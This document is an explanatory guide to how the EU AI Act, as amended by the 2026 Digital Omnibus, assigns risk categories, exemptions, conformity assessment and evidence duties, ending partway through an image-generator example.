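# Assurance and Conformity Assessment Across the EU AI Act's Risk Categories

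## What are the Act's risk categories, and what counts as assurance?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers companies and public bodies that develop, sell or use AI systems in the EU, and those based elsewhere whose systems produce output for use in the EU. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act by moving several dates and rewriting some of the rules. The amended text has been in force since 27 July 2026, but many guides still describe the earlier one.

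Duties under the Act increase with risk. A developer must prove that a system for a sensitive purpose meets detailed requirements, but has to prove almost nothing about an ordinary office tool.

### The four categories

The European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Article 5 of the Act prohibits the practices in the highest level, "unacceptable" risk. For example, an employer may not use software that infers workers' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

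Companies may sell and use high-risk systems only once the provider (the developer, or whoever markets the system under its own name) has shown that they meet the Act's requirements. A program that sorts job applicants' CVs, for example, is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment among the sensitive uses of AI. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, but it must record its reasons and register the system. Other systems are high-risk because they are products covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or help to keep such products safe. For products in Section A of that annex, such as medical devices and toys, the Act applies alongside the product law. For those in Section B, such as aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery, the sector's own rules impose the requirements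 on the manufacturer.

A customer-service chatbot belongs to the third level, which the Commission calls limited risk. Article 50 requires its provider to make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. All other systems, such as spam filters, are minimal-risk. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* put 85% of AI systems in this category. That estimate dates from the preparation of the Commission's 2021 proposal, before chatbots and image generators came into general use, so Article 50 probably covers a larger share of systems today than the estimate allowed for.

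Only the top two risk levels have names in the Act itself. Chapter II is titled "Prohibited AI practices" and Chapter III "High-risk AI systems", but Chapter IV refers only to "certain AI systems", and no chapter sets requirements for the rest. The terms "limited-risk" and "minimal-risk" come from explanatory material, where usage varies. The Commission's FAQ, for example, calls the third level "transparency risk".

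The labels are also misleading because the four levels can overlap. Under Article 50(6), the transparency duties do not affect the high-risk requirements, so both can apply to one system. A chatbot that interviews applicants and ranks them for an employer is high-risk because it is used in recruitment, and its provider must also ensure that applicants know they are talking to AI. Emotion recognition falls under three levels. Article 5 bans it in workplaces and schools, Annex III lists it as high-risk elsewhere, and Article 50 requires the deployer (the organisation using the system) to inform the people exposed to it. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind many chatbots, fall outside the four levels and are covered in a separate chapter.

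### Forms of assurance

Assurance is any activity that produces evidence that an AI system meets stated requirements. The Act's definitions, in Article 3, do not include the term. Assurance activities differ in who carries them out and in how far an outsider can rely on the result.

The developer of the CV-sorting program tests it by running it on past applications and measuring how often it rejects qualified people. For high-risk systems, Article 9(8) requires the provider to set the metrics and thresholds beforehand, so that it cannot choose a pass mark after seeing the score. The developer also documents how it built the program, which data it used and what the tests found. This documentation lets someone else examine the evidence, but adds no new evidence. If the developer then checks the program against the legal requirements and concludes that the program meets them, it has made an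 internal assessment.

In a third-party assessment, an independent body makes that judgement, and certification is the formal attestation that follows a favourable result. The Act requires neither for recruitment software. Under Article 44, certificates issued by notified bodies (assessors designated by member states) are valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems. Extending one requires a reassessment.

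"Audit" is the loosest of these words. It means a systematic examination against set criteria, which either a company's own staff or an outside firm can perform. A vendor's statement that its system passed an audit therefore means little until the buyer knows who the auditor was, what they could inspect and which criteria they used. Public authorities supervise under legal powers instead of a contract. A market surveillance authority, the public body that checks systems on the market, can demand proof of conformity from a provider and order it to correct or withdraw a system.

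Conformity assessment is a much narrower term than assurance. Article 3(20) defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Those requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, concern risk management, training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

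An ordinary chatbot or spam filter cannot undergo a conformity assessment in the Act's sense, because Section 2 does not apply to it. The vendor may test it or pay for a certificate against a private standard, which is assurance but does not entitle it to a CE mark under the Act. The definition does not require an outside assessor, so a provider's assessment of its own system under the Annex VI procedure is legally as complete a conformity assessment as one involving a notified body.

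### The product-law model

This procedure comes from EU law on ordinary goods, which also requires the CE mark on toys and electrical appliances. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the Act as a module of the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for product safety, which rests on Decision 768/2008/EC and Regulation (EC) 765/2008. Article 3 of the Act gives its own definitions of "provider", "placing on the market" and "substantial modification", so the paper goes a little too far when it says that such terms take their legal meaning from the framework and not from the Act. The older product law is still the natural place to look when their meaning is in doubt.

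Under this scheme, legislation sets only "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. European standards bodies then write the technical detail. Following their standards is voluntary, but a provider that follows a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal) gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes this benefit as a shift in the burden of evidence, because the provider can point to a shared method instead of defending its own in detail.

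Once the assessment is complete, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. Under Article 47(4), drawing up the declaration makes the provider responsible for compliance. Public authorities become involved once the system is on the market.

Unlike a new medicine, a high-risk AI system does not need a regulator's approval before it goes on the market. The Act relies on standards, conformity assessment and the provider's declaration instead of evaluation and authorisation by a public authority, which *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies as a basic choice of regulatory design. The CE mark on a high-risk AI system is therefore the provider's own statement that the system conforms. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, Article 48(4) requires its identification number to follow the mark, so a buyer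 who finds no number can infer that no notified body was responsible for the assessment.

### Product safety and fundamental rights

Product law developed around physical harm. An engineer can measure how hot a kettle's handle gets and compare that with the temperature that burns skin. The Act applies the same approach to rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. *The EU AI Act*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that combining product law with rights law can fail if it doesn't account for the structural differences between them.

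Assessing an AI system's effect on fundamental rights is difficult partly because rights are not precisely specified. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that they are often indeterminate, open to different interpretations and in tension with one another. Measurement cannot determine how much of one good to give up for another. For example, the provider of a CV-sorting program may need data on applicants' ethnicity to find out whether the program disadvantages a minority, which sets equality against privacy. Equalising error rates between groups may also increase the total number of errors.

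Standards will probably not settle it either. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) expects the harmonised standards on accuracy to deal mainly with procedure and to leave technical choices that involve value judgements to providers and, ultimately, enforcement agencies. A provider could then follow every step of a standard and still choose an error rate that an authority later finds unacceptable. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* warns that relying heavily on standards and self-assessment could shift regulatory power to private actors, and it calls for independent audits of high-risk systems.

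*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) offers a more hopeful reading. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The paper argues that this definition is compatible with the idea of harm to rights, though it seems to fit rights badly, provided that the assessor first considers what harm to rights lies in the system's purpose. The Act already balances such harm against the legitimate aims that the purpose serves. This gives the assessment a sensible order but leaves open how much harm is too much.

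FRA (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, interviewed providers, deployers and experts and reported that many people in the high-risk field do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. Interviews cannot show how common the problem is, but they suggest that a provider's good faith will not be enough. The legislators foresaw part of this problem. Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications, its own substitute for missing standards, under certain conditions, one of which is that the standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns".

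### When the rules apply

The dates below are those of the Act as amended.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; rules on notified bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 (transparency); most remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further prohibitions: AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, and those that generate child sexual abuse material. Also the end of a four-month transition for marking AI-generated content, open to systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
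| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for Annex I systems |

The Commission counts the two new prohibitions as one, so its overview lists nine prohibited practices. As of December 2026, all the prohibitions and Article 50 bind providers and deployers, but no provider yet has to put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment under the Act. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of companies. The assessment procedure is in Section 5 and kept the general application date of 2 August 2026. On a plain reading, there are no high-risk systems for it to cover until the classification rules apply.

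The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2027. The Omnibus entered into force six days before the first date and postponed the requirements by sixteen months for Annex III systems and twelve months for Annex I systems. In its recitals, the European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons: the standards and guidance that providers need were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. They concluded that keeping to the original timetable would have raised compliance costs without justification.

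According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested harmonised standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

Civil-society groups opposed the amendments as a whole. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital-rights organisations, calls them a rollback of safeguards that do not yet apply and warns that they make it normal to reopen hard-won protections. The legislators' case is also weaker than it first looks, because harmonised standards were never a legal precondition for compliance. Article 17 provides for companies that show conformity by other means, and providers of most Annex III systems assess themselves whether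 or not standards exist. The delay in standards made compliance more expensive and less certain, but not impossible. The new dates are fixed and will apply even if the remaining standards are not ready.

### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) exempts many older systems from the high-risk rules. If a provider placed a high-risk system on the market, or a deployer began to use it, before the rules for its type took effect, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply regardless.

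The Omnibus clarified the scope of this grace period, which is wide. Recital 39 applies it to a system's "type and model" rather than to each unit. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a recruitment system in November 2027, it may keep selling that model to new customers indefinitely after 2 December 2027 without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. Providers therefore have an incentive to reach the market early and leave the design unchanged afterwards.

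It is harder to say what ends the exemption. A recital of the original Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines that as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An older system never had an initial conformity assessment, so there is no plan to compare a change against. The language of units and models also suits a machine better than an online service that its provider retrains every few weeks.

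Providers and deployers of high-risk systems already on the market and intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 "in any case", which means even if the design never changes. This deadline applies only to existing systems, because the sentence is in the paragraph on systems already on the market, and the original recital presents it as an exception to the grace period, made for the sake of public accountability. A newly developed Annex III system that a benefits agency starts using in 2028 must therefore comply from the start. Some summaries wrongly present 2 August 2030 as a general deadline for the public sector. The law firm Cooley, for instance, lists it as the new date for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The European Commission's FAQ gives 31 December 2030 as the deadline for existing public-sector systems, which does not match Article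 111(2).

### Duties by category

| Category | Technical file | Testing | Outside assessor | Registration | CE mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | No | No | No | No | No |
| High-risk, Annex III | Yes | Yes, before sale or first use | Only for some biometric systems | Yes, in the EU database (national register for critical infrastructure) | Yes |
| High-risk, Annex I, Section A | Yes, combined with the product's own file | Yes, before sale or first use | Where the product law requires one | No, unless also an Annex III system | Yes |
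| High-risk, Annex I, Section B | Under the sector's own law | Under the sector's own law | Under the sector's own law | Under the sector's own law | Under the sector's own law |
| Annex III use, exempt under Article 6(3) | Only a record of the provider's reasons | No | No | Yes, in the EU database | No |
| Limited-risk (Article 50) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Minimal-risk | No | No | No | No | No |

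## Who decides which category a system falls into?

The provider decides which category its system belongs to. No authority has to approve that decision before the system goes on sale, and all the later duties depend on it. If a company wrongly concludes that its recruitment software is not high-risk, it will skip the risk management, the technical file and the conformity assessment. Customers won't be able to spot the mistake from the missing CE mark, because most software doesn't have one.

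Article 6(5) required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline and published a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. The consultation was due to close on 23 July, and the text was still a draft in September, according to the Commission's help page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Article 80 requires authorities to use them when they review a provider's classification.

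A provider must first determine whether its software is an AI system. Article 3(1) covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, so some automated decision tools fall outside the Act. If the software is an AI system and Article 5 does not prohibit it, the provider then checks whether it is high-risk under Article 6(1), which covers products, or Article 6(2), which covers listed uses.

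### Products and their safety components

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it is a product covered by Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires a third-party conformity assessment. The test is the same whether the manufacturer builds the AI into the product or a supplier delivers it later as a software update.

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The original Act did not define a safety function. The European Parliament and Council considered that this left providers unsure and risked making too many systems high-risk. The Omnibus therefore specified that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property. This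 definition covers software that stops a lift when it detects a dangerous fault, but not software that shortens waiting times.

The Omnibus also inserted three paragraphs into Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under paragraph 1b, however, a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. At first sight, this seems to undo much of the exclusion, because many functions designed for convenience can hurt someone when they fail.

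An example that the European Commission published before the amendment shows how the paragraphs fit together. An AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently has no safety function, but it is a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form. A system that only adjusts heating times to a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would at worst leave a room cold or raise a bill. The word "notwithstanding" means that paragraph 1b prevails whenever failure would be dangerous.

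On this reading, paragraph 1a changes little. A system with no safety purpose, whose failure endangers nobody and nothing, was never a safety component under Article 3(14), so the paragraph mainly gives providers of such systems a clear provision to rely on. Property may be an exception, because Article 3(14) refers to the health and safety of "persons or property", but paragraph 1b refers only to "health and safety". If a heating optimiser's failure could let pipes freeze and burst but hurt nobody, paragraph 1a might exclude the system and paragraph 1b might not bring it back.

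The failure test gives the provider less control over classification than the safety-function test, because a provider can define its system's purpose but not the consequences of a fault. The Commission's draft counts missed detections, false alarms, gradual loss of performance and late responses as malfunctions, and requires the danger to be more than theoretical. A manufacturer therefore has to work out what happens when the system malfunctions before it can conclude that the system is not high-risk. Recital 7 of the Omnibus could mislead a hurried reader because it explains why convenience functions are not safety functions without mentioning the failure test.

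Under paragraph 1c, a product does not meet the condition on third-party assessment if it needs that assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference. When a product does meet the condition, the manufacturer can still apply harmonised standards instead of using an outside body if the product law allows it. An AI system can therefore be high-risk under Article 6(1) without an outside body ever examining it.

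### Uses listed in Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area are high-risk. The Commission must review the list every year and can add or remove uses by delegated act, under the conditions in Article 7.

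A system's category depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Small differences in purpose can change the category. In the European Commission's examples, a system that ranks candidates for an employment agency is high-risk, but one that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker's own use is not. A tool that assesses a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, while one that uses company accounts to assess only companies is not. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list, because Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

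General-purpose products are harder to classify. A company that sells a chatbot for any office task may never mention recruitment, but an employer can still use it to compare applicants. The European Commission proposes treating a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

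This reading closes a loophole, but it does not fully fit the Act's definitions. The Commission gives particular weight to whether a high-risk use is reasonably foreseeable, although Article 3 treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose. If the final guidelines keep this approach, the provider of a general chatbot will have to either clearly exclude high-risk uses in all its materials or treat the chatbot as high-risk.

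The duty to classify can also pass to a customer. Under Article 25(1), an employer that takes a chatbot not classified as high-risk and sets it up to rank job applicants changes its intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Many employers may not realise that they have become providers.

### The four exemptions

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The provider must show that at least one of four conditions applies. These exemptions do not apply to products classified under Article 6(1). The examples below come from the Commission's draft.

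| Condition | A system that may qualify | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring applications or marking some as less useful |
| It improves the result of completed human work | Flags contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different result |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review | Checks completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
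| It performs a preparatory task | Gives a caseworker the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the individual case |

In its draft, the European Commission considers that a provider that meets one condition for the exemption does not also have to prove that the system poses no significant risk, even though some risk may remain. It adds that the conditions must be interpreted narrowly and in light of the rule on material influence. These two positions can lead to different answers in a close case. If a system performs a narrow task but affects many decisions, the Commission's emphasis on material influence suggests that the provider should give up the exemption.

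The exemptions are narrow. In one of the draft's examples, a system that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter performs a narrow procedural task, but a system that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk because that choice affects who can get the job.

An Annex III system that profiles people does not qualify for any of the exemptions. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. AI systems always involve automated processing, so the provider has to check whether the system uses personal data and whether it evaluates someone. Predicting people's behaviour from their age or height is profiling, but just grouping them by those characteristics may not be.

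The profiling rule can apply even when the people profiled are not the system's main subjects. The Commission describes a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions, which could qualify for the exemption on decision patterns. If the tool also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and is high-risk. Profiling makes a system high-risk only if the system has a use listed in Annex III. A music service that profiles its listeners to recommend songs has no such use, so Article 6(3) does not apply to it.

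### Extracting and ranking CVs

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs and copies each applicant's name, degrees, employers and dates into a database that recruiters can search. Annex III lists the analysis of job applications, so the provider has to consider whether an exemption applies. The tool processes personal data but does not evaluate anyone, so it does not profile applicants. The European Commission lists a very similar tool as an example of an exempt system, because its function is limited and it has no material effect on recruitment.

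The draft says that the tool performs a narrow procedural task, which is the condition in Article 6(3)(a), but mistakenly cites Article 6(3)(d), which covers preparatory tasks. Elsewhere the Commission accepts that both conditions may apply to procedural work done before the assessment begins, so a provider could reasonably record both.

The company then adds a feature that compares each CV with the job description and shows recruiters the five best matches. The tool now evaluates applicants and influences who gets an interview. It cannot be exempt because it profiles applicants, using their personal data to predict how suitable each one is for a job. It remains high-risk even if recruiters can ignore the ranking, and its provider will need the full evidence file the Act requires for such systems.

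The company cannot avoid this result by selling extraction and ranking as separate modules of one product. The Commission's draft treats modules as a single system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, and applies the same principle to AI agents that work together. The extraction module can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its results do not influence the assessment of applicants.

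Many real products lie between these two versions. Under the draft, converting degrees into standard categories is preparatory, but producing a competence profile that affects shortlisting is high-risk. A system can calculate "years of experience" from dates, but to calculate "years of relevant experience" it must judge which jobs count. A search function that puts the strongest candidates first would probably count as ranking, even if the company markets it as a convenience.

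Simple extraction can also do harm. If the tool fails to recognise a foreign degree, the applicant will be missing from every search for that qualification. The Act's test for safety components covers the consequences of failure, but the exemptions in Article 6(3) depend mainly on the system's intended task. A careful provider would measure extraction errors across different groups of applicants before concluding that the tool has no material influence, but the Act does not require this for an exempt system.

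### What a provider claiming an exemption must do

Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before it places the system on the market or puts it into service. The European Commission recommends that the record describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the use falls under Annex III, state which exemption the provider claims and why, and explain why the system does not profile people. The provider must give the record to national authorities on request, but does not have to send it to anyone beforehand or ask an outside expert to check it.

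The provider must also register itself and the system in the EU database under Article 49(2). The Commission's November 2025 Omnibus proposal would have abolished this duty and left only the internal record. The European Parliament and Council kept the duty, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in recital 22, but agreed to shorten the entry.

Section B of Annex VIII originally required nine items: the contact details of the provider, anyone registering on its behalf and its authorised representative; the system's name; its intended purpose; the exemption claimed; a short summary of the grounds for claiming it; whether the system was still on the market or in service; and the member states where it was available. The Omnibus deleted the summary of the grounds (point 7) and the list of member states (point 9).

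The public can still find out which exemption a company claims, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks, and what the company says the system is for. The entry no longer shows which countries the system is available in or why the company thinks the exemption applies, so researchers comparing entries will find it harder to spot weak reasoning. Authorities can see the full record, but the Act gives a rejected job applicant or a journalist no right to see it.

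Providers save little work, because they must still write down their reasons for the internal record, and summarising them in the database would have taken little extra effort. The list of member states was probably more of a burden for online services, whose providers would have had to keep it up to date. Article 49(4) places entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control in a non-public section of the database.

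The draft guidelines encourage deployers to check the database before buying a system. An entry shows only that the provider has claimed an exemption, not that an authority has examined or accepted the claim.

### How authorities can challenge a classification

Article 80 lets a market surveillance authority review a claimed exemption if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. The authority evaluates the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds the system is high-risk, it must require the provider to bring the system into compliance and can set a deadline. If the system is used in other member states, the authority also informs them and the Commission.

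A provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk requirements. Article 80 does not provide for a fine if a provider made an honest mistake and corrects it in time. This is fair to small companies dealing with unclear rules, but it also means that a doubtful claim carries fairly little risk of a fine unless the authority can prove what the provider intended.

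Authorities may use the database to choose which systems to check, but the shorter entries will make this harder. An inspector in Portugal can no longer use the list of member states to find systems available there, and must request each provider's record to compare the stated reasons. Complaints may reveal some cases, but an applicant whose CV a system misread will often not know the system exists.

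Article 80 also applies only where the provider has relied on Article 6(3). A provider that believes its system has no use listed in Annex III does not have to document that conclusion or register the system. For example, under the European Commission's draft, a tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's specifications can have a listed use but be exempt, so its provider must still register it. A tool that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements has no listed use, so its provider does not have to register it. If a provider wrongly concludes that its system has no listed use, the authority has to find the system without the database and rely on its general powers.

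Article 80 already applies, but authorities will have no exemptions to review until the classification rules for Annex III systems take effect in December 2027.

### How consistently do people classify systems?

A rule that relies on self-classification works well only if different providers reach the same answer about similar systems. An early study suggests this will be difficult. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies under the drafts of the Act. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and could not decide about the remaining 40%.

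Those figures are now out of date because the study came before the final list of uses, the exemptions as enacted and the Commission's examples, which settle many common cases. The study also measured how often the assessors were unsure, but did not test whether several people, working separately with the same description of a system, would put it in the same category. Such a test would show more directly how far authorities and buyers can rely on providers' classifications.

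## What assurance applies to prohibited practices?

The Act requires no conformity assessment for practices prohibited by Article 5, and neither passing an assessment nor meeting the high-risk requirements would make them lawful. For example, a company may one day lawfully put a CE mark on software that reads shoppers' emotions, but an employer who uses it on staff will still break the law. Article 60 lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions before sale, but only "without prejudice to the prohibitions under Article 5".

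Providers also don't have to file proof that their systems fall outside Article 5. If a provider decides its product is not a banned manipulation tool, it doesn't have to record that decision, as it would if it claimed an exemption from the high-risk list.

| Article 5(1) | Prohibited practice | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour | Only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to |
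| (b) | Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Same harm condition |
| (ba) | Generating realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their consent | Separate tests for providers and deployers |
| (bb) | Generating child sexual abuse material | Same tests; defences in national law |
| (c) | Scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits | Only if it leads to unjustified, disproportionate or out-of-context harm |
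| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases from the internet or CCTV | Only untargeted scraping |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses exempt |
| (g) | Using biometric data to infer race, beliefs, union membership or sexual orientation | Some labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired data exempt |
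| (h) | Live remote biometric identification by police in public spaces | Bans use, not sale; three exceptions |

Evidence matters most when police rely on an exception to point (h) and when a provider has to show that its safeguards keep a system outside points (ba) and (bb).

### Screening a system against Article 5

The main aid to screening is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (February 2025). The guidelines are not binding. Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

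The Commission breaks each prohibition into conditions that must all be met, so a provider can check them in turn and stop if one is not. For emotion recognition, the provider would check whether the system infers emotions, whether it does so from biometric data such as a face or voice, whether it is used in a workplace or school, and whether the medical or safety exception applies. Point (f) does not mention biometric data, but the Commission takes that condition from the Act's definition of emotion recognition. Software that infers mood only from the wording of emails therefore falls outside the ban.

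Small differences in use can decide whether a practice is prohibited. In the guidelines' examples, a call centre may not track its employees' anger through their voices, but it may track its customers' anger. It may also use such a tool to train employees if the results do not reach the personnel department or affect anyone's promotion. Nobody can verify that condition by inspecting the software, so a careful employer would keep a record of who can see the results.

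A system that is exempt from a ban will usually be high-risk. *AI Act in practice*, a report by the German technology news site heise online, describes the boundary between high-risk and prohibited systems as hard to draw because the Act leaves many of its terms undefined.

The Commission expects more than a check of the intended purpose for general-purpose systems. Providers should also build in effective and verifiable safeguards against foreseeable prohibited uses, as far as these are feasible and proportionate, and exclude such uses in their terms. This was only guidance in 2025, but the Omnibus has since made a similar expectation law for sexual material.

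### Live facial recognition by police

Point (h) covers systems that identify people at a distance as they pass a camera. Searching recorded footage later is not "real-time" identification and falls under the high-risk rules instead. Police may use live identification only for three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
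- to find suspects in the serious crimes listed in Annex II, where the maximum sentence is at least four years

Under Article 5(5), these exceptions apply only if a member state has passed a law that allows such use, and that law may allow less than the Act does. Police may then use the system only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for.

Before police use real-time remote biometric identification to search a railway station for an abducted child, they must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, as defined in Article 27. The assessment describes how and for how long they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong. In similar cases, police may rely on an earlier assessment. Article 27 itself does not apply until December 2027, but Article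 5(2) already makes the assessment a condition of use, so the sensible reading is that the assessment must cover what Article 27 lists now.

Police must also register the system in the non-public section of the EU database. In a justified emergency, they can start using it first and register it without undue delay.

Each use then needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The police must present objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate, and must limit its duration, area and targets to what is strictly necessary. If the case is too urgent to wait, they may begin without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. Even with authorisation, they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal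 effect on someone based solely on a match.

Finally, police must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. Those authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes aggregated figures, including the number of authorisation requests and their outcomes. Readers can therefore see how often courts refuse requests, but not whether any particular search was justified.

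This is the strictest prior check in the Act, but it focuses much more on the use than on the technology. Article 5(3) does not require the police to give the court an error rate. If a system wrongly matches one face in a thousand and 50,000 people pass through the station in a day, it will produce about 50 false alerts in the search for one child. The court must weigh the consequences for everyone concerned, so it has good reason to ask for the error rate. Until December 2027, however, no provider has to put such a system through a conformity assessment, and a system that police already use by then may go without one until August 2030.

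### The safeguards test for sexual material

Points (ba) and (bb) have applied since 2 December 2026, and Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt. The Commission did not include these points in its Omnibus proposal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that political groups in the Parliament and several governments pressed for bans on intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material.

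Most of Article 5 turns on what a system does or how someone uses it. For these two points, legality can also turn on the quality of the provider's precautions. Under Article 5(1a), a provider may not put a system on the market in either of two cases:

1. Generating the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse.

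A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency does not break the law by using a poorly protected image generator for ordinary work, and neither does a user who generates a prohibited image by accident.

Recital 12 lists measures that could count as safeguards. The Act does not specify what evidence a provider should keep for each measure, so the right-hand column below shows what would be useful.

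| Safeguard in recital 12 | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Data cleaning | What the provider removed from the training data, and how it searched |
| Refusal training | Refusal rates before and after training |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Settings in force for each version |
| Runtime prompt guardrails | Share of harmful requests blocked, by language and phrasing |
| Content classification and filtering | Missed detections and false alarms on a labelled test set |
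| Usage restrictions | Limits on photo uploads or accounts, and attempts to evade them |
| Abuse detection | Number of accounts flagged, and what the provider did about them |
| Notice and action | Time from a report to a correction |

A provider does not need every item on the list. Its measures must be reasonable for the particular system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. The recital's "sufficiently reduce" is more lenient than the article's "reliably prevent". A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, so a provider that relies on the softer wording takes a risk. Providers do not have to file test results, but because the measures must work "demonstrably", a provider without any results will struggle to defend its safeguards when an authority asks about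 them.

The ban on intimate material also has limits that affect what a filter should block. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. It does not cover cartoons, nudes of invented people, images that reveal no intimate parts, or edits that don't make an existing image more explicit, such as a new background. The material is lawful if the person depicted has given explicit consent. A provider whose system is meant for such images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

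### Example: a general image generator

Suppose a company sells an image generator through a website where users can describe a picture or upload a photograph and ask for changes. The company's terms forbid sexual content, and its marketing shows product photos and holiday cards. Sexual deepfakes are not the system's intended purpose, so its legality depends on the second case in Article 5(1a).

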